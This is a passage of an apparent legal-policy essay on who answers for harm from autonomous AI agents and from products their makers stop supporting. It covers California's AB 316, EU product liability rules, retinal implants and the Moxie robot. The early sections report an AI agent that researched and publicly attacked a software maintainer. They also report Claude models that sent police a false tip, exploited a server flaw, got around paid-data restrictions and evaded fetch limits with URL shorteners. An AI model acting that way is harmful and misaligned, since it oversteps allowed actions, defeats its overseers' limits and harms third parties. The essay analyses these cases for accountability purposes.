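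The agent needed a model for everything it wrote, and each model provider, by contrast, could have cut off its access to that provider's own models. But the operator switched between models from several companies, and no company saw everything the agent was doing. A provider would probably have needed a complaint identifying the account before it could act, and Shambaugh did not know whose account it was.

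### California's rule against blaming the AI

The operator's statement amounts to saying that the agent did it by itself. California no longer accepts that as a legal defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316 and in force since January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would therefore apply to OpenClaw's author and the model providers as well as to the operator.

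The rule does not make any of them automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether others were at fault.

Suppose a maintainer in Shambaugh's position sued the operator for defamation in California. The maintainer would first have to identify the operator, perhaps by asking the court to order GitHub or a model provider to name the account holder. The maintainer would then need to point to a false statement of fact. Calling someone a gatekeeper is probably an opinion, but Shambaugh wrote that the agent's posts also contained obvious factual errors, and some might qualify.

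The claimant would also have to show harm to their reputation. Shambaugh answered the attack on the day it appeared and thought his reply had worked, at least for now. A claimant whose reply is effective may have suffered less harm.

Fault would probably be the hardest issue, because the operator could say that nobody would expect a bug-fixing agent to research a stranger and attack him. Shambaugh's own writing would support this defence, since he called the case the first of its kind and the instruction file unremarkable. The claimant could reply that the operator told an agent to blog often and to answer people as it liked, and then did not check what it published. If the operator blamed the agent for adding the line about not standing down, the claimant could answer that the operator let it edit the file. The claimant's reply seems stronger, though a court might disagree. Later operators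 will find the defence harder to use, because they can read about this case.

The operator could also try to share the fault with OpenClaw's author and the model providers, but not with the agent, because the rule refers to the fault of a "person or entity" and software is presumably neither. A claim against the author or the providers might rest on product liability instead, and they could not use the AI's autonomy as a defense either.

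AB 316 matters most if the agent acted on its own, the explanation Shambaugh considers 75% likely. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent was their tool, and if no AI was involved, the rule does not apply. But the rule also helps a claimant who cannot tell which explanation is true. Without it, the operator could argue in their defense that the agent acted on its own, when only they have the logs that might disprove it. The operator might still make much of the same argument as evidence about foreseeability, and the wording of the rule does not settle how far they could go.

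### A developer that kept control

Anthropic had a similar problem in July 2026 with a system it both created and operated. In an automated test, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

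Anthropic's instructions ruled out buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, typing in personal data and sending anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the website had never forwarded it to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

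Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The report also describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the government agencies involved and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such actions.

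Anthropic kept control but was still slow to detect and report the false tip. It could then stop the whole category of tests that had produced the tip. MJ Rathbun's operator heard about the complaints much sooner, because the agent passed them on, but did little about them.

Records also helped. A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in transcripts that the scan had missed, so the company searched about 481 million transcripts, selected more broadly. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.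 The search found no other cases as severe, and Anthropic notified everyone affected by the four.

The people harmed were also in very different positions. Shambaugh had to reconstruct the agent's activity himself and appeal to its unknown operator through his blog. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police officials could meet Anthropic's representatives. The officials could also check part of the company's account against their own records.

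Shambaugh drew a similar contrast with a news organisation. The technology news site Ars Technica covered his case and published quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to criticise, and the site had a reputation to protect. Shambaugh wants rules that make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners and hold their operators liable, and he wants online platforms to be required to enforce those rules.

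### New owners for AI that nobody can trace

Such rules will not catch every operator, and some AI systems may have no operator left to find. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes using property law to find new custodians for these systems. The paper considers AI that can earn money and pay for its own computing without human oversight. If nobody owns such a system, nobody is liable for its accidents, and nobody pays tax on its income, so it can undercut competitors that do pay.

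When people can trace an AI to its creator, Fagan would apply accession, the legal principle by which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. In one example, a company tells its patent-searching AI to generate profit, and the AI secretly sets up a business of its own. Fagan would give the business to the company, because all the AI's work depended on the company creating it. The law could also hold the company strictly liable for the AI's acts, even those the company could not have foreseen.

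An AI can become untraceable if it carries no identification and its owner loses track of it, or if another AI creates it without any sign of where it came from. An owner might also hide the connection deliberately, for example by having the AI pay its bills with anonymous cryptocurrency. Under Fagan's rule, if an untraceable AI is on a server that only one firm uses, that firm becomes its owner. If it is on a large cloud service, it goes to the first person who gets decrypted access to it and takes custody.

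The second rule, first possession, traditionally gives a wild animal to whoever captures it. Fagan prefers this rule to giving the AI to the cloud company, which has no more reason than anyone else to improve the AI. If an AI is too costly to capture, or is harmful, a government or charity could offer a bounty to whoever first captures or destroys it. Government ownership by default would achieve little, because the government would not control the AI until someone had captured it. Fagan acknowledges that American law and cloud contracts, which restrict unauthorised access to computers, would have to change to permit these captures.

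This proposal would have been hard to apply to MJ Rathbun, because for six days nobody outside could tell who ran the agent or whether anyone was still in charge of it. An abandoned agent can look exactly like one whose operator is anonymous, so someone who tries to rescue an agent that seems abandoned might be stealing it. A waiting period after a public notice would help, but a harmful agent would keep running in the meantime. And if an agent has been copied, someone who captures one copy does not control the others.

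Fagan's rules also deal better with the AI's future conduct than with the harm it has already done. A new custodian could supervise it, pay its taxes and be liable for what it does next. But few people would volunteer to take it over if they also had to pay for its past accidents. If they were exempt, its earlier victims would still have nobody to claim from. Fagan notes that courts sometimes hold a company liable for the acts of its successor, especially when the succession helps it to avoid liability. By the same reasoning, an original owner who turns up later should still be liable for what the AI did before its capture. Otherwise, an owner could escape old claims by hiding until somebody else took the AI over.

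## What manufacturers owe after the sale

The maker of an ordinary product loses most of its control over the product when it sells it, and courts have had to decide what the maker still owes the product's users. American judges often start from the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors. The restatement is not binding, but many state courts have adopted parts of it.

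### Warnings and recalls in American law

Under section 10 of the restatement, a seller must warn people about a danger after the sale if a reasonable person in the seller's position would do so. Four conditions must all hold:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
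- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

None of these conditions requires the seller to control the product. The duty can arise from what the seller learns after the sale, so the product need not have been defective when sold. The delivery-robot manufacturer would probably meet all four conditions after the collision, even without its key, because it has only one customer and knows how to reach them.

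The Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 10 in *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999). The folding wing of a cultivator, a machine that breaks up soil, had fallen on a farmer. The manufacturer had learned of similar accidents, and a competitor, Deere, had already begun warning owners of its own cultivators. The jury found for the farmer, but the court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors to weigh factors such as how easily the manufacturer could have found the machines' owners.

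Section 10 usually applies when someone brings the seller new information. Most sellers do not have to look for dangers, though they may have to investigate if they have good reason to suspect a serious one. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices have a stricter duty to keep testing and monitoring their products. A manufacturer that stops reading fault reports may not breach a general duty to monitor, but it will struggle to plead ignorance if the reports were already alarming.

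Under section 11, by contrast, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and then carries it out carelessly. The Michigan Supreme Court had similarly held in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), after a press brake (a machine that bends sheet metal) injured a worker, that the manufacturer had no duty to recall the machine or fit it with newer safety equipment.

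The main reason for requiring warnings but not recalls is cost. Manufacturers keep making their products safer, and if every improvement obliged them to recall older models, they could not predict what a sale would eventually cost them. The Michigan court also thought that legislatures and government agencies could compare the costs and benefits of a recall better than juries could. An agency can study a whole product line rather than the single injury before a jury.

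The argument from cost is weaker for products that receive software over the internet. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and delivered the change mainly as a software update. A manufacturer that can repair a whole fleet this way has less reason to stop at a warning. But the argument about expertise still applies, because a hasty update can introduce new dangers, and a jury may struggle to judge whether an update was ready.

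After a handover, a second company may also have a duty to warn. Under section 13, a firm that buys another manufacturer's business may have to warn the earlier customers if, for example, it agrees to maintain their machines. Although the firm did not create the danger, it now has a relationship with the people who face it.

### Statutes of repose

Some American laws, called statutes of repose, end a manufacturer's liability a fixed time after an event such as the sale, so they can bar a claim before the injury happens. Under an ordinary statute of limitations, the time limit usually starts later, when someone is injured or discovers the injury.

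In Texas, a claimant generally must sue within fifteen years of the sale, unless the manufacturer promised in writing that the product would last longer. A federal law, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, sets an eighteen-year limit on most claims against makers of small aircraft. When a new part replaces an old one, another eighteen-year period begins for the new part.

These laws let companies and their insurers close their accounts on old products. They also spare courts from judging decades-old designs after witnesses have died and records have disappeared. But they apply whether or not the product is still in use. A person injured by a sixteen-year-old machine in Texas may have no claim, even if the manufacturer expected such machines to run for thirty years.

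A statute of repose may not cover a manufacturer's conduct after the sale. In *Erickson Air-Crane v. United Technologies* (1987), a case about a helicopter, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the state's time limit for product claims did not apply to negligence after the sale. Under that approach, a manufacturer could be liable for careless advice it gave last year even if it is too late to sue over the product's design.

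### The Citicorp Center repairs

People expect more of makers than the law requires. Engineers often cite the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, as a case in which a professional corrected a design after handing it over. Joe Morgenstern told the story in a 1995 *New Yorker* article, *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*.

The tower opened in 1977. It stands on large columns at the middle of each side because a church occupies one corner of the site. In 1978, a student's questions led its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to look at the design again. He calculated that winds striking the tower diagonally increased the load on some of the steel braces by 40%. He had also learned that the builders had bolted the joints between the braces instead of welding them, which made the joints weaker. He estimated that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would come about once every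 sixteen years if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying.

LeMessurier no longer controlled the building, so he could not repair it himself. He told the architect, the insurers and Citicorp, and Citicorp agreed to the work. For about two months, welders worked at night to attach steel plates over more than two hundred joints. City officials prepared an evacuation plan, and for a few days a hurricane seemed to be heading for New York. But those in charge told the public little about the danger, and the full story came out only with Morgenstern's article.

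Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reanalysed the tower's wind loads in 2019 and concluded that diagonal winds were not the threat LeMessurier had calculated, so the repairs may not have been necessary. This does not show that he was wrong to act, because he had to decide on the evidence available in 1978, and waiting for certainty could have led to thousands of deaths.

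The secrecy is harder to defend. Citicorp needed a warning because it could pay for repairs, but tenants and neighbours could also have acted on one by staying away during storms. LeMessurier also relied on being able to find the owner and get its cooperation. A manufacturer with a hundred thousand robots in private homes would have to persuade each owner, unless it could still update the robots itself.

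### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Its definition of a product includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as the system's manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

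The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 law. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left a one-day gap between the two laws. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December".

Only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They normally have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But a court must presume a defect if, for example, the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence or the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect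 or causal link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. They must also consider when it left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale.

Article 11 lists the manufacturer's defences. One protects a manufacturer if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence fails, however, if the defect is due to one of the following and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

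- a digital service that the product needs in order to work
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates that were necessary to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

The meaning of "control" is therefore crucial. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it supplies, authorises or consents to software updates or modifications. It also has control if it is able to supply updates, directly or through someone else. Recital 19 confirms that this ability is enough. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a directive's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not rules in themselves.)

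Under this definition, a manufacturer that stops maintaining its robots remains in control if it could still send them software, but not if it has lost the power to change them. Responsibility for later defects still depends on control under the directive, but the directive makes it difficult for a manufacturer to claim that it has lost control.

Under recital 50, liability for later defects can cover machine-learning algorithms as well as updates. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought it unjust to hold the maker of a learning lift responsible for behaviour the maker could not predict, but under recital 32, designing a lift that can behave unpredictably is a reason to hold the maker liable.

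According to recital 51, the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates", so nobody can use it to make a manufacturer write one. But someone harmed by the lack of a security update can claim compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer is not liable if supplying or installing the update was beyond its control, for example because the owner did not install it.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Recital 52 refers to the state of knowledge throughout the period of control, so a manufacturer that keeps control for ten years may have to answer for dangers that scientists discovered in the ninth year.

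Contracts cannot limit or exclude liability to an injured person, so software licences of the kind Nissenbaum criticised give no protection against these claims.

### How long security updates must continue

A separate law, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), does require updates for most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. According to its recitals, manufacturers provide security updates too rarely and inconsistently, and buyers know too little to choose secure products.

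Under Article 13, the manufacturer sets a support period during which it must deal with security flaws. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support will end. The manufacturer must keep each security update available for ten years after issuing it or until support ends, whichever is later.

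The Act also requires a manufacturer that is about to close and can no longer meet its obligations to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. This gives users time to prepare, but it does not ensure that anyone will repair the product.

Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties, including the support period, begin on 11 December 2027. A robot sold in November 2027 could therefore fall under the new liability rules but have no required support period.

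The two laws reinforce each other. If a manufacturer ends support too early and someone is injured as a result, the breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

### Which countries are ready

The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

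Germany has since passed its law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the bill had passed that week. The German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's public consultation ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent parliament a bill by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

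Delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Until a country passes a law to implement the directive, an injured person has to rely on existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The person may also be able to sue the state for failing to act on time.

National laws will also differ on defects that nobody could have discovered. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence for such defects, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law does not include it. A manufacturer whose robot develops dangerous behaviour that no expert could have detected might therefore escape liability in Sweden but not in Finland.

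### A household robot from 2028 to 2039

Suppose a company puts a learning household robot on the market in January 2028 and sends it updates until January 2033. The robot injures one person in June 2035 and another in 2039.

If buyers can expect such a robot to work for ten years, the company should probably have supported it for longer than the five-year minimum under the Cyber Resilience Act. The early end of updates would then help both victims show that the robot was defective, provided the lack of updates caused their injuries.

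The company's liability to the first victim depends largely on what caused the injury. Suppose the robot's arm was always too strong, and it crushes the victim's hand. The defect existed when the robot was sold, so the end of support makes no difference. The company is liable unless it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, a defence that only some countries allow.

Next, suppose the arm is safe, but in 2034 the robot learns to save time by carrying boiling water through a crowded kitchen and scalds the victim. If the company could still send updates, the robot's software was within its control, and it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale. If it had lost that ability in 2033, it could argue that the habit was a new defect outside its control. The victim would reply that the defect was in the original design, which allowed the robot to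 learn such a dangerous habit. Recital 32 supports the victim, and this seems the better reading, because otherwise almost any learned behaviour would count as new.

Liability is harder to determine if an attacker exploits an unpatched security flaw to take over the robot and drive it into the victim. The attacker's crime does not reduce the company's liability. If researchers reported the flaw in 2032 and the company ignored them, it failed to supply a necessary update while it still had control. If researchers first found the flaw in 2034 and the company could still have sent an update, it is probably liable. If it could no longer send one, it could argue that the robot became unsafe only after the company had lost control. The victim could reply that the faulty code was there from the start, and the company would then have to show that nobody could have discovered the flaw before 2033.

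Suppose the company issued an update in 2032 that would have prevented the accident, but the owner refused to install it. The company is not liable for the robot's lack of that update, but it may still be liable if the robot was already defective when sold. A court can reduce or refuse compensation for the owner's carelessness if the owner is the victim, but that carelessness does not reduce what the company owes a visitor for the original defect.

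The table gives the likely results for the 2035 injury, assuming the victim can prove that a defect caused it.

| Cause | Company can still send updates in 2035 | Company lost that ability in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | Liable | Liable |
| Behaviour learned in 2034 | Liable | Probably liable, because the design allowed it |
| Security flaw found in 2034 | Probably liable | Uncertain |
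| Owner's refusal to update | Liable only for a defect present at sale | Liable only for a defect present at sale |

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. That would normally give the first victim until at least June 2038. But the right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, which is January 2038, so the victim has only about two and a half years.

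The second victim is generally too late to sue, whatever the cause. The directive extends the ten-year period to 25 years only if the injury appeared too slowly for the person to sue in time. If the robot's cleaning spray damaged someone's lungs in 2032 but the illness appeared in 2039, that person could sue until January 2053, subject to the three-year limit. A person the robot knocks down in 2039 cannot use the longer period, because the injury is immediate.

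One possible exception is a substantial modification, which starts a new ten-year period. Under recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. If the robot learned by itself in 2031 to lift people out of bed, a new period might run until 2041, and someone it dropped in 2039 could still claim. The company was sending updates in 2031, so it would have difficulty arguing that the change was outside its control.

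This exception may work badly in practice. A court would have to find out when the robot's behaviour changed, perhaps eight years after the event, and would need logs that the company or owner may have deleted. A company could also write a very broad risk assessment, hoping that no later behaviour would count as unforeseen, but it would then have to explain why it did not design the robot to avoid the dangers it had foreseen.

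### Does the law reward manufacturers for giving up control?

One objection to this whole approach is that a manufacturer liable for later defects only while it has control has a reason to give up that control. Keeping control also weakens its defence that a defect was undiscoverable, because the defence is then judged against more recent scientific knowledge. A cynical manufacturer of the household robot could stop updates in 2033, destroy the key that authorises them and tell anyone injured through a newly discovered flaw that it is no longer responsible for the robot.

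Under the directive, a company that closes its update team still has control of the robot if it has the ability to supply updates. The meaning of "ability" is less clear. A company that has kept its key but dismissed every engineer who understands the robot can technically send software, but it may have nothing useful to send. If courts require practical ability, a company could lose control under the directive by neglecting its staff and records. Testing whether it could restore the service at reasonable cost would avoid rewarding neglect.

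A manufacturer that appoints another firm to send updates still controls them, because updates that a third party supplies with the manufacturer's consent count as within the manufacturer's control. The arrangement therefore resembles delegation more than transfer. It is less clear whether the manufacturer keeps control if it sells the whole business and the buyer no longer needs its consent.

The way a company gives up control may also create liability. Suppose it sends a final update that makes the robots reject all later software. That update is software within the company's control, so if it makes the robots unsafe, the company is liable. Victims could also argue that a robot with years of use ahead of it was already defective when it left the company's control, because nobody could repair it afterward. This argument would be harder to make if the company instead destroyed a key on its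 own premises, since the robot itself would not have changed.

Companies also have financial reasons to keep control. They remain liable for original defects for ten years, and updates can repair many of those before they hurt anyone. Suppose that from 2033 a company expects to pay €6 million for injuries from original defects without updates, but only €1 million with them. Running the update service would cost €1 million, and claims over newly discovered flaws another €2 million. Keeping control would then cost €4 million, €2 million less than giving it up.

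Updates will save the company less as the robots age, because by 2036 many of them will have broken down and the remaining claims over original defects will be close to expiring. But the company will still have to pay engineers who understand old software. It will therefore probably be most tempted to give up control between the end of the required support period and the end of the ten years. During the support period, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the company to keep dealing with security flaws. After ten years, most claims under the directive will have expired whether or not the company kept control.

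If a flaw comes to light in those middle years that nobody could have found earlier, a company that can no longer send updates has a good chance of escaping liability under the directive. National law might still help the victim, because the directive leaves fault-based claims intact. The victim could argue that destroying the key was careless, much as Porter traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. But the victim would have to prove fault, which the directive was meant to make unnecessary.

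Legislators could close the gap by treating a manufacturer that voluntarily gives up control as if it still had control. That rule would need exceptions for cases such as a company destroying a key because thieves are about to steal it, or giving owners control so they can hire someone else to maintain their robots. Punishing such decisions could make people less safe. A better rule might end the manufacturer's liability for new flaws only if the manufacturer had left somebody else able to repair the product or given owners a safe way to retire it.

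No definition of control helps injured people much if the manufacturer is bankrupt or no longer exists. In these cases, Article 8 allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably ones not funded with public money.

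## Retinal implants whose maker stopped supporting them

The Argus II, made by the Los Angeles company Second Sight, was a retinal implant that gave blind people crude artificial vision. Its users depended on the company for parts, repairs and safety advice, much as the supermarket depends on the maker of its delivery robots, although the implant was not an autonomous system. In 2020 Second Sight nearly ran out of money and stopped supporting the implant. Most public knowledge of the case comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), an investigation based on interviews with patients, doctors and a co-founder of the company.

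### How the implant worked

A small camera on a pair of glasses sent video down a wire to a processing unit, which users typically wore on a belt. The unit reduced each image to 60 black-and-white pixels and sent the pattern back to the glasses, which beamed it to an antenna on the outside of the eye. The antenna passed the signal to 60 electrodes on the retina, which stimulated the eye many times a second and made users see flashes of light. Users saw shades of grey that came and went as they moved their heads. Some could make out the stripes of a crosswalk, while others struggled to see even simple shapes.

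The implant treated retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that destroys the eye's light-sensing cells. European regulators approved it in 2011 and American regulators in 2013. According to *Visual Prosthetic Development and Implantee Needs* (2024), 388 people eventually received it. *Visual Neurorestoration* describes a trial of 30 people in which 96% became better at locating objects and 57% at judging movement, but 30% had at least one serious adverse event.

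Second Sight charged about $150,000 for the Argus II in the United States and still lost money. In July 2019 it wrote to users that it was phasing out the device to concentrate on Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain directly. It promised to keep a full team of customer care and rehabilitation specialists, and said it had secured future supplies. A former engineer told IEEE Spectrum that the company "didn't really support the basic Argus after that".

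On 30 March 2020, Second Sight announced that it was laying off more than 80 of its 108 employees and winding down, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. It did not tell its patients, and within weeks most of its equipment was up for auction.

### What happened to the users

Ross Doerr, who received his implant in 2019, learned of the layoffs when he called his rehabilitation therapist. She had just lost her job and told him he would not get the software upgrades he was expecting. He then developed severe vertigo, and his doctor ordered an MRI scan to rule out a brain tumour. An MRI scanner's magnetic field can interact with the implant, so hospitals had instructions to contact Second Sight first, but nobody there answered. Doerr had a CT scan instead. It found nothing, but he told IEEE Spectrum that he still did not know whether he had a tumour.

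Jeroen Perk, who lives in the Netherlands, used his implant for up to nine hours a day. In November 2020 his processing unit fell from his belt and shattered. He considered having the implant removed, but first asked other European users for spare parts. A patient who no longer used the device and a doctor with a spare unit responded, and by February 2021 he could see with the implant again.

Terry Byland has an implant in each eye. Both still worked when IEEE Spectrum interviewed him, but he knew of no way to get them fixed if they failed. Barbara Campbell's implant had already failed in 2013, while she was changing trains in the New York subway. Second Sight was still in business then and tried to repair it, but failed. She left the implant in her eye because removing it meant another risky operation.

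Second Sight had a limited stock of glasses and processing units that could help users. According to Strickland and Harris (2022), in *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark*, the company wrote to users about this stock only after the two journalists began reporting the story for IEEE Spectrum.

### A company with a new name

Second Sight never went bankrupt. In June 2021 it raised $57.5 million from investors and promised to focus on Orion. Lack of money explains why it abandoned its users in 2020, but is a much weaker excuse for not supporting them in 2021.

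The company that wrote the 2019 letter still exists. According to Vivani Medical's *Form 10-K*, Second Sight merged in August 2022 with Nano Precision Medical, a developer of drug-releasing implants. Nano Precision Medical became a subsidiary of Second Sight, which then renamed itself Vivani Medical. Adam Mendelsohn, chosen to lead the combined company as chief executive, had told IEEE Spectrum that it would try to do what was ethically right by the users. He also called the past "simply not relevant to the new future". But if a company's duties rest on its conduct, Vivani still owes the users whatever Second Sight owed them.

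Vivani Medical later moved Second Sight's assets and some of its liabilities into a subsidiary, Cortigent. In July 2026, it announced in *Vivani Announces Entry into Merger Agreement* (2026) that Cortigent would merge with a listed company, ClearOne. According to Koff's *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (2026), ClearOne had already sold its audio-conferencing business and ended 2025 with $220,000 in unrestricted cash. Cortigent had no operating revenue, and its auditors doubted that it could stay in business. In October, Nasdaq decided to delist ClearOne, which planned to contest the decision, according to secwatch.observer's *ClearOne gets Nasdaq delisting notice after missing $2.5M stockholders' equity rule* (2026).

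Akodad, Haon and colleagues (2026) report in *Orphan medical devices* that since the merger the company has resumed limited technical help and replaced external parts from its remaining stock. FDA records show that the agency approved redesigned external equipment in February 2021, but nobody can repair or replace the implants themselves.

Many users have stopped using their implants anyway. In a Cleveland Clinic study by Jonathan Shirian, Alex Yuan and Aleksandra Rachitskaya, reported by the news feed bionic vision (2025), none of the 13 recipients still used the device, though nearly half said they would have it implanted again. The group is too small to show how much the loss of support contributed, and some people had stopped using the implant while Second Sight was still helping them.

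A French rival, Pixium Vision, did go into liquidation, in January 2024. The American company Science Corp acquired its retinal implant, Prima, and won approval to sell it in Europe in July 2026 (Landymore, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, 2026). Pixium had developed Prima for macular degeneration, which is much more common than retinitis pigmentosa, so a buyer could hope for large sales. Second Sight's technology also went to new owners, but they wanted it for Orion. Investors will rescue a product that can still earn money, but supporting people who already have a discontinued implant brings in very little.

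### Repair and compensation

Perk's processing unit broke when it fell on the floor, and Doerr missed his scan because nobody answered the telephone. Neither harm came from a defect in the product, so Perk would probably have had no claim under the EU's product liability directive. Even a successful claim would have brought him money rather than the spare processing unit he needed.

Bankruptcy also affects the two duties differently. A bankrupt manufacturer cannot pay compensation from its own funds, but its liability insurer may still be able to. Repairs need parts, tools, records and people who understand the device, and a failing company sells or dismisses these first.

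The law does little to keep retinal implants supported. Akodad and colleagues found no duty in American or EU law to keep supporting an implant once it stops being profitable. EU rules now require six months' notice before a manufacturer withdraws a device, but medical-device law has no equivalent of Britain's procedure for self-driving companies that close. Second Sight had to collect follow-up data on its early trial participants, but Vivani Medical states that this requirement ended in 2020 with the American regulator's approval. Formal monitoring of that group therefore stopped in the same year as support for the implants.

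### Moxie, a robot that needed its maker's servers

The Californian company Embodied sold Moxie, a talking companion robot for children, for about $800. Moxie was closer to an autonomous system than the Argus II because it generated its own replies. It used a language model on remote servers and could not talk without them. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. It warned that the robots would stop working and that most owners would get no refund. Parents had to explain to young children that a robot they treated as a friend would soon stop talking.

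Embodied then released OpenMoxie, a free program that replaces the company's servers. An owner runs it on a home computer and pays an AI company for access to a language model. This let some robots keep talking after Embodied closed, which is more than Second Sight did for its users. But only families with the technical skill to set it up could use it, and it could not fix a broken motor.

The robot also needed a final update from Embodied before it could connect to a different server. Owners would have had no ordinary way to install that update once the company's servers had closed, so the program's release was useful largely because Embodied published it while it still had control.

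Releasing OpenMoxie preserved the product, but it also shifted responsibility for supervising the robot from Embodied to parents. Embodied had designed Moxie's conversations for children and could correct them for every family at once. A parent who runs the replacement server becomes the robot's operator and has to notice if it says something harmful, even though parents had bought the robot partly because a company would supervise it.

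### Paying for support in advance

Akodad and colleagues propose that regulators approve an implant only if its maker has a plan for continued support. The plan would specify how long support will last, where spare parts will come from and how another company could take over the technology. The maker would pay for it by setting money aside or contributing to a fund shared with other manufacturers, an arrangement the researchers call "exit insurance".

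Some invented figures give an idea of the cost. If Second Sight had put 5% of the $150,000 price for each of its 388 recipients into a single trust, the trust would have held about $2.9 million. That would have paid for a helpline, a parts store and an engineer, at $600,000 a year in total, for nearly five years, which was long enough to replace Perk's processing unit and answer Doerr's hospital.

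Lifelong support would have cost far more. *The cost-effectiveness of the Argus II retinal prosthesis in Retinitis Pigmentosa patients* modelled 25 years of costs and benefits and assumed that the company would regularly support users, although nobody had paid for decades of support. At $600,000 a year, 25 years of support would cost $15 million, which, spread across all the devices, is about a quarter of the price of each. The real figure would be lower, because the fund would earn interest and the number of users would fall.

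The money would have to be in a trust that creditors could not touch, or it would be lost if the company went bankrupt. The conditions for releasing it matter just as much. A fund that paid out only on bankruptcy would have given the Argus II users nothing, because Second Sight narrowly avoided going bankrupt. It would be better to release the money once the company stopped answering calls or supplying parts, whatever its finances.

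Insurance would spread the cost, but an insurer would charge most to the companies most likely to fail. If it thought Second Sight had an even chance of abandoning the product, a fair premium for the $15 million of support would be about $7.5 million before the insurer's own costs. A compulsory fund could charge every manufacturer the same rate, but large, stable companies would then subsidise their riskier competitors.

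### Depositing parts and source code

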